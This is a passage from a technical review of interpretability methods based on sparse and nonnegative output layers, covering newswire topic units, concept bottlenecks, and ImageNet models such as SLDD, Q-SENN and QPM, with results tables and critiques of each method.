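Ayinde and Zurada trained larger networks on all ten digits, with 196 units in the first hidden layer and 20 in the second, and on all five NORB categories, with 200 and 20. They trained every network ten times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training, for their method, an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the earlier penalty from Hosseini-Asl and colleagues.

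| Training method | MNIST before fine-tuning | MNIST after fine-tuning | NORB after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 73.5% | 97.7% | 81.4% |
| Squared penalty on negative weights | 84.4% | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Squared penalty with smoothed L1 term | 84.7% | 97.4% | 81.2% |

The first column gives some support to the idea of part-based features. Before fine-tuning, the hidden units have been trained without class labels. At that stage, the output layer classified digits much better from units trained with a penalty on negative weights than from those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This suggests that strokes are more useful to an output layer than the ordinary autoencoder's blurrier features, although the output layer's weights could still be dense.

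Fine-tuning removed this advantage. Afterwards the ordinary network was 0.3 percentage points more accurate on MNIST, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images. The difference is small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p < 0.001 in Ayinde and Zurada's own test). They nevertheless conclude that their network lost no significant accuracy, because the two nonnegative networks did equally well on MNIST (p = 0.812). On NORB, even between those two, the network with the older penalty was more accurate, by 0.5 points (p = 0.001).

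Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that their nonnegative networks classified significantly better than networks built from ordinary sparse autoencoders. The two papers share an author, two of their image collections and most of their settings, so the disagreement suggests that gaps this small depend on details of training.

More recent evidence also suggests that requiring nonnegative weights reduces accuracy on digits very little. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a median accuracy of 99.19% on MNIST for an unrestricted convolutional network, which reuses the same small sets of weights across the whole image. A version with restricted weights reached 99.16%. The method enforces nonnegativity by replacing any negative parameter with a weight of exactly zero, so it is stricter than a penalty. MNIST is easy by current standards, though, and the same constraint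 could reduce accuracy more on a harder task.

These accuracy figures come from networks whose output weights no one has interpreted. Ayinde and Zurada traced an image through their three-digit network but don't report its overall accuracy, and they measured the accuracy of their ten-digit network without interpreting its output weights. Their pictures of strokes and dots show the hidden units of autoencoders before fine-tuning for classification, which could have changed those units. The ten-digit network's 200 output weights would fit in one diagram. Working out what each of the 20 units in its last hidden layer detects would be harder, because each receives input from all 196 units in the layer below.

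## What can be read from a newswire classifier?

A newswire classifier's input weights are easier to interpret than a digit classifier's because its inputs are words. A reader can sort a hidden unit's input weights and list the words with the strongest ones, whereas in a digit classifier the reader has to judge by eye whether the weights form a stroke. If the list begins "grain, wheat, crop, corn" and the unit's only large output weight is to the topic "grain", anyone can see in a few seconds that the unit detects stories about grain.

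Hosseini-Asl et al. and Ayinde and Zurada both tried this on Reuters-21578, a collection of 1987 Reuters newswire stories. They kept only the ten most frequent topics, including company earnings ("earn"), acquisitions ("acq"), foreign exchange ("money-fx") and crude oil ("crude"). Their version has 11,413 stories and 12,317 different words.

### Turning stories into word lists

The networks treat each story as a bag of words, so they receive a number for each word but no information about word order. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues use TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a word a high number if it is frequent in the story and rare in the rest of the collection. The words are stems, such as "agricultur" and "monei", so related forms count as one word. The researchers point out that adding up words doesn't easily give the meaning of a document, but a group of informative words can reveal its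 topic, which is all the classifier has to find.

Nonnegative weights suit this kind of input because no word can lower a unit's activation. In an ordinary network, a unit might have a large positive weight for "oil" and an equally large negative one for "olive". A list of the unit's strongest positive words would omit "olive", even though its weight is just as large.

Both teams cut the 12,317 words to 200 before training these networks. They dropped very rare and very common words, then ranked the rest by information gain, a measure of how well a word predicts a story's topic. Because the topic labels helped choose the 200 words, any list drawn from them will contain topical terms, whatever the unit has learned. The sign that a unit has learned a topic is that many of the words on its list belong to the same topic.

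### Seven units with names

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 15 hidden units on the 200 words, then looked at the 20 words with the largest weights to each unit. They published the lists for seven units and named each unit after the topic its words suggested. The table gives the five strongest words for each unit and a word that fits the name less well.

| Name | Five strongest words | Less fitting word (rank) |
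|---|---|---|
| ship | ship, london, vessel, tonn, strike | york (19) |
| crude | oil, barrel, vessel, cash, explor | farmer (16) |
| earn | qtr, rev, dividend, loss, quarter | gulf (16) |
| acq | prime, bank, acquir, barrel, pct | barrel (4) |
| money-fx | rate, dollar, tax, monei, japan | rice (17) |
| grain | grain, wheat, crop, corn, agricultur | earn (10) |
| trade | trade, export, japanes, currenc, deficit | barrel (6) |

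Most people would name the "grain" and "earn" units correctly without help ("qtr" is short for quarter and "rev" for revenue). The "acq" unit is much harder to name. "Acquir" ranks third and "merger" eleventh, but the two strongest words, "prime" and "bank", suggest interest rates, and "barrel" and "explor" suggest oil. The unit may respond to takeovers in the oil industry, or it may be polysemantic and respond to several unrelated subjects. The list alone doesn't show which, and a reader who already knew the ten topics could easily choose "acq" by elimination.

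These names come entirely from input words. The autoencoder had learned without topic labels and had no output layer when the researchers named its units. They write that a unit whose strongest words concern one topic can serve as a detector for that topic, but that also depends on the weights in the output layer added later. The "acq" unit could have a larger output weight to "crude" than to "acq", and the eight units without published lists could matter more to some topics than the seven with names. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues don't show the output weights, although 15 units and ten topics give only 150 of them, and printing them would have let readers check whether each unit's largest weight was to the topic in its name.

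After fine-tuning, a network of this size with the penalty on negative weights reached 81.15% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, compared with 78.60% for the ordinary sparse autoencoder. Three other networks, trained with inputs or hidden units randomly switched off, scored between 72.12% and 78.04%. The gap of 2.55 percentage points over the ordinary sparse autoencoder is larger than those the same researchers found on digits and toys, which were both below one point.

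Before fine-tuning, the nonnegative network scored 57.18% and all four rivals scored exactly 39.00%. Four different training methods are unlikely to produce the same score by chance, so each rival probably gave the same answer for every story, presumably the most common topic. The ordinary sparse autoencoder seems to have done the same on the toy photographs, where it scored exactly 20.00% with five categories. If so, the rivals' output layers had learned almost nothing, and the 18-point gap is weaker evidence for the quality of the word groups than it appears. The gap after fine-tuning is better evidence that the nonnegative units are useful, although it doesn't show that their names are right.

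### Ten topics on five units

Ayinde and Zurada traced topics back through the output weights to the input words. Their network has 200 input words, ten units in its first hidden layer, five in its second and ten topics, so it has just 50 output weights. For each first-layer unit, they list the ten words with the strongest weights to it in a column, and they draw the later weights as squares. A reader can start from a topic's row, find its strongest second-layer units, see which first-layer units excite them, and read those units' words.

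They did this for two topics:

| Topic | Strongest second-layer units | Weaker unit | Columns of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| earn | 5, then 3 | 4 | 1 and 4, then 3 |
| acq | 5 and 3 | 2 | 1, 4 and 3, with a little of 6 |

The two topics share their strongest units, which isn't surprising because there are only five units for ten topics. Combinations of units can still separate the topics. There are ten ways to choose two units from five, so each topic could have its own pair. Suppose each topic had a weight of 1 on both units in its pair and 0 on the others. A story that fully activated only units 3 and 5 would give one topic a logit of 2, six topics a 1 and three topics a 0. Only 20 of the 50 output weights would be nonzero, but each unit would count for four topics, so it wouldn't make sense to name a unit after any one of them.

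When two topics share their strongest units, the weaker weights can determine which topic is predicted, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the biases are zero and both topics have a weight of 4 to unit 5 and 2 to unit 3. "Earn" also has a weight of 1 to unit 4, and "acq" has a weight of 1 to unit 2. If a story activates units 5, 3, 4 and 2 at 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the logits are 4.9 for "earn" and 4.7 for "acq", so the classifier predicts "earn". Units 5 and 3 add 4.6 to both logits, so the difference comes entirely from unit 4, which adds 0.3 to "earn", and unit 2, which adds 0.1 to "acq".

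In the real network, the weights to units 5 and 3 probably differ somewhat between earnings and acquisitions, so those units may also help to tell the two topics apart. A reader can't see this from a list of each topic's strongest units, which shows only why the network assigns a story to a company-news topic and not, say, grain. To see why it assigns the story to earnings and not acquisitions, the reader has to subtract one topic's row of weights from the other's.

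This makes the smaller weights important, but the published reading of them is inconsistent. Ayinde and Zurada first say that the words in column 3 excite unit 3, one of the two strongest units for both topics. They then say that column 3 connects only to unit 4, and that it is the least relevant column because unit 4 has the smallest output weights.

The two statements can't both be true. If column 3 connects only to unit 4, the words that excite unit 3 remain unidentified, and the explanation of both topics loses one of its main parts. Column 3 would still matter, because "earn" uses unit 4 a little while "acq" uses unit 2 instead, and few other things separate the two topics. An error like this is easy to make when the evidence is a picture of shaded squares. Printing the 50 weights between the two hidden layers would have shown which statement was correct.

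Ayinde and Zurada compare the diagram with one for a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. The dropout network has many weights of both signs, and they judge the nonnegative one much easier to understand. They don't report either network's accuracy on Reuters, because their accuracy table covers only digits and toys. A classifier with five units before its output layer might often confuse "earn" and "acq", and its weights would then be a poor guide to what distinguishes the two topics.

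In another experiment, Ayinde and Zurada plotted 500 test stories about grain, crude oil and foreign exchange by their activations in a network with 20 hidden units. The stories formed three distinct groups. The hidden units clearly carried information about the topics, but the plot doesn't use the output weights.

The idea of reading newswire topics from nonnegative weights is older than the networks in both of these papers. Chorowski and Zurada compared the patterns their nonnegative classifiers learned with those from principal component analysis and nonnegative matrix factorisation. Both methods are standard ways to summarise data without class labels, and the second describes each story as a sum of word groups, with no subtraction. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues say Chorowski and Zurada's classifier learned directly from the topic labels, without first training as an autoencoder, so the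 labels could shape its hidden units from the start. *Sparse Representation Learning of Data by Autoencoders with L1/2 Regularization*, by Li, Zurada and Wu, also uses Reuters stories, but its penalty makes the activations sparse rather than the weights.

### Concepts chosen in advance

More recent news-topic classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which has too many hidden units and input weights to read as word lists. Researchers therefore insert a layer of named units, called a concept bottleneck, and fit a sparse output layer to it. AG News, a collection with four topics (world, sport, business and technology), has replaced Reuters-21578 as the usual test.

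Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such a classifier in five steps:

1. They ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each topic, which gives 216 concepts for AG News.
2. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning scores every story against every concept.
3. They correct the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it belongs to a different topic from the story. They also set negative scores to zero.
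4. They train a language model, RoBERTa, with an added layer of 216 units, so that each unit's activation follows the corrected scores for one concept.
5. They replace negative activations with zero and fit an output layer with an elastic net penalty that is 99% L1.

The finished classifier is 94.53% accurate on AG News, compared with 95.08% for a standard fine-tuned RoBERTa model. The output layer reduces accuracy only slightly, and each of its units has had a name from the beginning.

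The correction in step 3 accounts for much of this result, since accuracy is 90.09% without it. It also changes what the names mean. Suppose a business story reports the sale of a football club and mentions a championship. The similarity model may correctly give the story a high score for a concept such as "championship results". If that concept came from the list for sport, the correction sets the score to zero because the story's label is business. Training therefore teaches the unit to respond to championships only in sports stories, which makes it partly a detector of the topic itself. The correction thus partly builds in the positive weights that a reader later finds between "sport" and sports concepts.

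Sun and colleagues asked people to check the units, which the Reuters papers don't report doing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept matched the stories that most strongly activated its unit. On AG News the average was 4.53, compared with 2.73 for a model whose concept labels came from a language model and covered only 1,000 stories. The ratings are good evidence for the second step of a reading, what each unit responds to, at least on the stories that activate it most. They wouldn't reveal the problem with the football club, because if a unit doesn't activate on business stories, the raters will see only sports stories.

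In another task, workers compared the two models' explanations, each made up of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction. They preferred the explanations from Sun and colleagues in half of the comparisons, a figure not specific to news. People can judge this way whether an explanation sounds sensible, but not whether the prediction would change without the concept. The researchers' worked example of removing a concept is about restaurant reviews.

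A layer with 216 units and four topics has 864 output weights before the penalty removes any. The paper's main text gives the strength of the penalty but not the number of weights that remain. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes image classifiers with the same mixture of penalties, adjusted to leave each class 25 to 35 nonzero weights. It reports that decisions remained interpretable with good accuracy. For AG News, the same number would be 12% to 16% of each topic's 216 weights. A person could read a list of that length, though it is longer than the two or three units that Ayinde and Zurada named for each topic.

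### Features chosen afterwards

Instead of choosing concepts first, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, let a sparse autoencoder learn features from the hidden layers of a language model called Gemma, then keep only the features that the task needs. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same hidden layers, and pick features that help a linear output layer to imitate it. At each round they calculate the residual $R$, the part of the teacher's outputs that the features chosen so far can't reproduce. They then score each candidate feature $j$ by

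$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^\top R \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert_2}$$

where $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists the feature's activations on all the stories. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The score is high if the feature is active on the stories where something is still missing. To save time, they consider only features that are active on words the teacher relies on and the current selection neglects.

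Selection removes a hidden unit from every topic's row at once, while an L1 penalty can remove it from one row and leave it in another. The remaining units can have nonzero weights to all four topics, so with about 94 features on AG News, each topic can have about 94 output weights, around three times the image yardstick.

Cancellation may be less of a problem than in an ordinary layer of this size, because the weights on early features must give reasonable answers without later features to correct them. At each step of training the final weights, the researchers keep only the features selected up to a randomly chosen point and set the rest to zero.

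The results depend heavily on the teacher. Stammer and colleagues tried one teacher trained on the news topics and another that was a language model answering without training on them. For comparison, they fitted a linear output layer to all the active features. To compute the interpretability score in the table, one language model describes a feature from the stories that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activation on new stories. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

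| Output layer on AG News | Features | Accuracy | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with trained teacher | 94 | 90.36% | 0.469 |
| All active features, same setting | 31,477 | 90.42% | 0.327 |
| Selected with untrained teacher | 30 | 70.50% | 0.094 |
| All active features, same setting | 9,710 | 88.25% | 0.157 |

With the trained teacher, the researchers discarded more than 99% of the features and lost almost no accuracy. The features they kept were easier to describe than the average feature, but a correlation of 0.469 is modest, since a description with that score accounts for only about 22% of the variation in its feature's activation. No people checked the descriptions in this test, and the paper leaves verifying automatically generated concept names as an open problem.

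Other researchers look for concepts in an existing classifier. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) extracts them with sparse autoencoders, in some models from the layer just before the classification head. It measures the concepts' completeness, causality and interpretability on AG News. Measuring causality addresses whether the concepts affect the classifier's predictions, which ratings of names and explanations do not. Here too, "sparse" refers to activations, not output weights.

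Stammer and colleagues got their shortest list (30 features) and their worst classifier from the untrained teacher. These features were also harder to describe than the average feature in the same setting. A short list helps a reader only if it contains the right units, and here the selection had copied a teacher that was only about 70% accurate.

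## Does a sparse output layer work in large image and text models?

The newswire classifiers choose among at most ten topics. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a short list of hidden units for each class would save a reader far more work there, provided the classifier still performed well. Wong and colleagues tested this by refitting the output layers of several image and text networks with sparse weights, and much of the later work builds on their results. The image networks included ResNet-50, and the text network was BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Both were standard choices in 2021 but are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

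### How much accuracy a sparse layer loses

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class were enough to keep accuracy within two percentage points of the dense layer's. The results on other tasks and networks varied:

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07% | 73.48% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 61.23% | 59.99% |
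| Places-10, standard ResNet-50 | 83.30% | 77.40% |
| Positive or negative sentences (SST) | 91.51% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% |
| Insulting comments | 72.72% | 77.14% |

During training, the robust network saw images altered to fool it, which tends to make its units' feature visualizations easier to recognise.

On Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene such as volcanoes and laundromats, the sparse layer lost 5.9 points of accuracy, more than three times the loss on ImageNet. This is partly because of the 5% threshold used to choose a layer from the regularisation path, and a denser layer might have kept more of the accuracy. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) criticises such thresholds as ad hoc and proposes a model that infers which concepts are present in each example.

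Wong and colleagues also write that toxicity classifiers can generalise better with a sparse layer, but of the twelve toxicity layers whose accuracy they list, only the one for insults improved. The largest loss was 8.5 points, in a classifier for threats.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Looking at the largest weights of the dense layer instead of refitting it failed for the sentiment classifier (SST). Wong and colleagues ran the same test on their other networks, using the ten largest weights per class for images and the five largest for text.

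| Network | Layer | All weights | Largest only | Rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, standard | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, robust | Dense | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| ImageNet, robust | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| Places-10, standard | Dense | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% |
| Places-10, standard | Sparse | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
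| SST | Dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| SST | Sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

In the sparse ImageNet layer, the ten largest weights per class give nearly the full layer's accuracy by themselves, and removing them lowers accuracy to 10.84%. In the dense layer, the ten largest weights per class and the other 2,038 give about the same accuracy alone, and both are far less accurate than the full layer.

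Places-10 shows why the test needs both halves. In the dense layer, the ten largest weights classify scenes as well as all 2,048, but the classifier loses only 2.1 points without them because the other units carry much the same information. The first result is therefore not enough to conclude that those ten units explain the classifier. The ten largest weights are both sufficient and necessary only in the sparse layer.

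Five weights can't always summarise a refitted layer. In three of the twelve toxicity classifiers, the sparse layer scored between 67% and 72% with all its weights and 50.00% with only the five largest. Since half of the test comments were toxic, the cut-down classifier probably gave the same answer every time. The five units might still carry useful information, because deleting the other contributions can leave the bias too high or too low. Refitting the bias after the deletion would show whether they do, but Wong and colleagues don't report doing this.

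### Can people predict the classifier's answers?

Wong and colleagues next asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the robust ResNet-50's outputs. The sparse layer in this study was 57.65% accurate and used 39 units per class on average. In each task, workers saw feature visualizations of five units that the layer used for one class, along with the units' weights, but not the class name. They then guessed which of three photographs had the highest predicted probability of that class.

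Workers chose correctly in 63.0% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. Some of these tasks could not be solved just by recognising the object in the visualizations and finding it in a photograph, because the photograph with the highest probability belonged to a different class and the model was responding to something else in it. Workers still chose correctly in 57.3% of those tasks with the sparse layer, compared with 30.6% with the dense one.

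This is good evidence that five units represent a sparse row better than they represent a dense one. It is weaker evidence that the sparse layer uses more recognisable units, because five units are about an eighth of an average sparse list and a far smaller share of a dense row. Workers who saw the dense layer therefore had much less of the relevant information, and so would anyone who read only its largest weights.

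The photographs were also far apart in the model's ranking. One came from the top 0.01% of the test images for the class, or five images out of 50,000. The others came from the 98th to 99th percentiles and the 90th to 95th. Nobody had to choose between two photographs with nearly equal probabilities, which would be a harder test of whether people understand the classifier.

### Changing the answer on purpose

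A reader who knows which units drive a class, and what activates them, should be able to change the classifier's answer by changing the input. For the sentiment classifier, Wong and colleagues listed the words that most raised and most lowered each unit's activation. They then altered sentences in three steps:

1. They found the units for which some word in the sentence counted as evidence for the predicted sentiment.
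2. They picked one of these units and its word at random.
3. They replaced the word with a random one that moved the unit's activation in the opposite direction.

Changing "likable" to "irritating" in one sentence lowered its positive-sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense layer.

Replacing praise with criticism would lower the score in almost any sentiment classifier, so the gap between the two layers is more informative than the 73.1%. The gap may arise because the dense layer gives large weights to misleading units. Its second most prominent unit for positive sentiment responds to negative words, so a swap based on that unit could make a sentence more favourable. The procedure also picks units at random, and many units in a dense layer may have too little weight to change the answer.

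For images, the researchers first looked for patterns that the classifier associates with a class. Workers saw photographs from two classes that share a unit and described what the photographs had in common. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Some of these patterns were in the background, such as water for "snorkel" and a chain-link fence for "ballplayer". When the researchers pasted water or a fence into photographs of other things, the sparse layer's prediction changed to the associated class, while the dense layer's prediction changed only in some cases. The researchers describe the effect on the sparse layer as consistent but don't give a success rate.

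They also used the weights to explain errors. Suppose the network chose class $p$ when the correct class was $l$. The unit that did most to favour the wrong class is the one with the largest value of

$$\gamma_j = (w_{pj} - w_{lj})\,h_j$$

Setting this one activation to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet, and 26% (5,673 images) for the robust network. Workers who didn't know either class judged that the responsible unit's visualization matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen unit. So the unit was usually responding to something people could see. In one example, the network mistook an object for maracas because of its red tips, so adding training photographs of maracas without red tips might help.

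This method can explain an error only after someone has found it, because calculating $\gamma_j$ requires the correct class. Wong and colleagues also don't say how many of the dense layer's errors could be corrected in the same way. But the sparse weights can suggest where to look for errors, since the network confuses two classes more often when they share more units. For example, it often confuses piers with suspension bridges, two classes that share several units.

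### Is the refitted layer a different model?

The main objection to this method is that refitting the output layer creates a new model, so someone could understand the sparse layer perfectly and still be wrong about the original classifier, which is the one in use. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can rely on different units and make different mistakes.

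Wong and colleagues' best evidence comes from two BERT classifiers for toxic comments. Toxic-BERT was known to treat mentions of nationality, religion or sexuality as signs of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT had been trained to avoid this. In Toxic-BERT's sparse layer, such words made up 27% of the words listed for the units that count towards toxicity. The bias was harder to see in the dense layer, where such words made up only 7.5% of those listed, even for the ten units with the largest weights.

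In Debiased-BERT's sparse layer, identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words listed for units that count against it. This suggested that adding such a word could disguise a toxic comment. When the researchers added "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse model had correctly labelled toxic, 74.4% of the labels changed to non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT, which has a dense layer, classified 62.2% of the same comments as non-toxic.

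The sparse layer had therefore led them to a fault in the original model that was hard to find from the original weights. But this is one word in one classifier, and they don't report how often a neutral word has the same effect. In the three examples they print, the sparse layer's scores start at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, so a small change was enough to reverse the label. The result supports using a sparse layer to generate hypotheses about the original model, which then need testing on that model.

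### Do people notice mistakes when they can see the weights?

Predicting a model's output and noticing when it is wrong are separate abilities. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. A linear model has the same form as one row of an output layer. The model's inputs in these experiments were quantities such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, so participants didn't have to work out what they meant.

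Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight. The model predicted the same price for each apartment however it was presented, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, which agrees with the result for sparse layers. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its weights, even though this would have made their estimates more accurate.

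The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. This happened in three of the four experiments. The exception was the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference disappeared for people who saw a message about the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the weights gave people too much information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

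Longer lists of weights may make this worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse than any other group at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. A row of 20 to 30 output weights is even longer, and the reader must also interpret each unit in it. But developers examining a classifier would have more time and expertise than these participants, so the result may not apply to them.

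The study's researchers used the model's weights to work out where it would fail, and designed the three-bathroom apartment on that basis. Wong and colleagues similarly use sparse layers to search for inputs that would mislead a classifier. The experiments give less support for showing weights to someone who has to judge decisions one at a time.

### Training the units to fit the weights

If 20 to 30 weights per class are too many to read comfortably, the penalty can be increased until about five remain, but refitting alone then loses a lot of accuracy. In two ImageNet comparisons in *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), refitting alone gave 58.0% and 62.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the dense ResNet-50.

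They recovered most of the loss by retraining the hidden units to suit the sparse layer. Their SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision", takes four steps:

1. Train a dense network with an extra term in the loss that encourages the units to respond to different parts of the image.
2. Select 50 of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer. An adapted version of Wong and colleagues' solver adds one unit at a time, choosing the one with the largest column of weights across all classes.
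3. Fit a sparse output layer to these 50 units, with an average of five nonzero weights per class.
4. Fix the output weights and retrain the rest of the network.

For ImageNet they skipped the first step and started from a network that was already trained. Retraining raised accuracy considerably:

| Units available | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 72.8% |

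With all 2,048 units available, the retrained model was slightly more accurate than the dense network, though its extra training may explain the difference. Five units per class can therefore be enough on ImageNet if the units can adapt to their weights.

Wong and colleagues' method fits a new output layer to units that are already trained, and the weights show how that layer uses them. The SLDD-Model fixes the output weights first and then continues training the units. A unit's meaning may change during this retraining, so a reader has to interpret it afterwards. The SLDD-Model can't explain an existing classifier, but it avoids the objection about refitting if people use the sparse model in place of the dense one.

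### Why a short list can be uninformative

The most accurate version above has 2,048 units available. The reason to keep only 50 is that a network with many units can give each class a unit of its own. A reader might then learn that "goldfinch" depends on one unit and that this unit responds to goldfinches. That would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the network recognises a goldfinch, because earlier layers would already have recognised it.

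Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, compared sparse output layers on two ready-made versions of ResNet-50. The layer on the newer version reached 66% accuracy with 1.1 units per class, while the layer on the older version reached 58% with 4.7. But the newer version's most important unit supplied 44% of the total size of the contributions to the predicted class, compared with 3% in the older version. The researchers concluded that the newer version's units were already class detectors, and they used the older version for their experiments.

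When there are fewer units than classes, it is impractical for each class to have a unit that detects only that class. With 1,000 classes, 50 units and five units per class, each unit is connected to 100 classes on average. Every class can still have its own combination, because there are over two million ways to choose five units from 50.

A shared unit could still act mainly as a detector for one class if its weight to that class were much larger than its other weights. Q-SENN prevents this by setting every nonzero weight to either $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$. It keeps the largest weights, an average of five per class, sets $\alpha$ to their average size and discards the rest. It then retrains the hidden units and repeats these steps several times. On ImageNet, this reduced the most important unit's share of the contributions from 47.3% in the SLDD-Model to 30.7%. If five units contributed equally,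 each would have a 20% share.

Q-SENN also did better when backgrounds were misleading. In the TravelingBirds dataset, each species appears against a typical background in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. The dense ResNet-50 scored 39.4% and Q-SENN scored 67.3%. Refitting a sparse output layer to the dense network gave only 36.0%, so the improvement depends on retraining the units, and sparse output weights alone don't stop a network from relying on backgrounds.

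### Five units with equal weight

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) simplified the output layer further in *QPM* (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model). In their model, every class has exactly five units, each with a weight of 1. All other weights are 0 and there are no biases, so a class's logit is the sum of five activations.

To decide which units to use, they start from a dense network and solve

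$$\max_{w,\,s}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{j} a_{kj}\,w_{kj}\,s_j \;-\; \sum_{j}\sum_{j'} r_{jj'}\,s_j\,s_{j'} \;+\; \sum_j b_j\,s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the model keeps unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{kj}$ is 1 if class $k$ uses that unit and 0 otherwise. The number $a_{kj}$ is the correlation between the unit's activation and membership of the class. The second sum discourages selecting units with similar patterns of correlation, as measured by $r_{jj'}$. The last sum favours units that respond to a small area of the image, which have a larger $b_j$. The solution must keep 50 units, assign five to each class and give no two classes the same five.

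Finding a good solution for ImageNet takes about 11 hours, even after the researchers relax some of the constraints. They then retrain the hidden units with the output weights fixed, as in the earlier models. The table compares the methods on ImageNet and on two datasets with similar-looking classes, one of 200 bird species and one of 196 car models. All the methods start from ResNet-50, and each sparse method uses about five units per class.

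| Method | Units used on ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense output layer | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Refitting only | 1,627 | 58.0% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 72.7% | 84.5% | 91.1% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 74.3% | 84.7% | 91.5% |
| QPM | 50 | 74.2% | 85.1% | 91.8% |

Equal weights make it easy to compare two classes. In one QPM, "Doberman" and "Rottweiler" share four units, which add the same amount to both logits. The difference between the logits is therefore the activation of Doberman's fifth unit minus that of Rottweiler's. The researchers' pictures show that these two units respond to the head. When a photograph didn't show a Doberman's head, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler. A reader could have predicted from the weights that such a photograph would be hard to classify.

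Similar classes are also more likely to share units in a QPM. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species that people had described most similarly and compared their rows of output weights. The similarity of the rows was 47.9% of the similarity in people's descriptions, compared with 29.2% for the SLDD-Model and 2.5% for refitting alone. Closely related birds therefore had almost no units in common in the refitted layer, possibly because the penalty left only a few weights for each species, mostly on units that distinguished it from its relatives.

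These measures don't show that people understand the models. The choice of five units comes from a 1956 psychology paper, which estimated that people can consider seven things at once, give or take two. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that experiments with people are still needed to measure how interpretable Q-SENN is. The QPM paper adds that polysemantic units probably still occur in such models.

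*CHiQPM* (2025) continues this work by arranging its explanations in a hierarchy, and it can return a set of related classes when the exact class is uncertain. *DINO-QPM* (2026) fits the same kind of output layer to visual foundation models, large image networks trained for general use. *MonoQPM* (2026) tries to split the units into separate concepts.

### Named concepts and random ones

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* builds image classifiers in much the same way as the concept bottleneck for news topics, whose units were named before training. CLIP, an image-and-text model, scores how well each concept matches each training photograph, and the last step is again to fit a sparse output layer.

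The solver from Wong and colleagues is still common for this last step. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses it for three kinds of concept bottleneck. In *CI-CBM* (2026), a bottleneck that learns new classes over time, a sparse output layer was slightly more accurate than a dense one on two image collections. In the paper's example of a dense layer, the top concepts each contribute little to the predicted class, and the many concepts below them contribute more in total, so naming the units isn't enough to show what drives the prediction.

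A concept's name may not describe what its unit has learned. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that some concepts in popular models are irrelevant to the images or describe things that no image can show. High accuracy does not rule out this problem, because a bottleneck with enough concepts can classify well even if they are meaningless.

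*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a version of this claim. Suppose an image network produces a list $z$ of $d$ numbers, and $k$ concept units combine them using a matrix $W_c$ of random weights. With output weights $\tilde{w}$ and no bias, the score for a class is

$$\tilde{w}^\top W_c\, z$$

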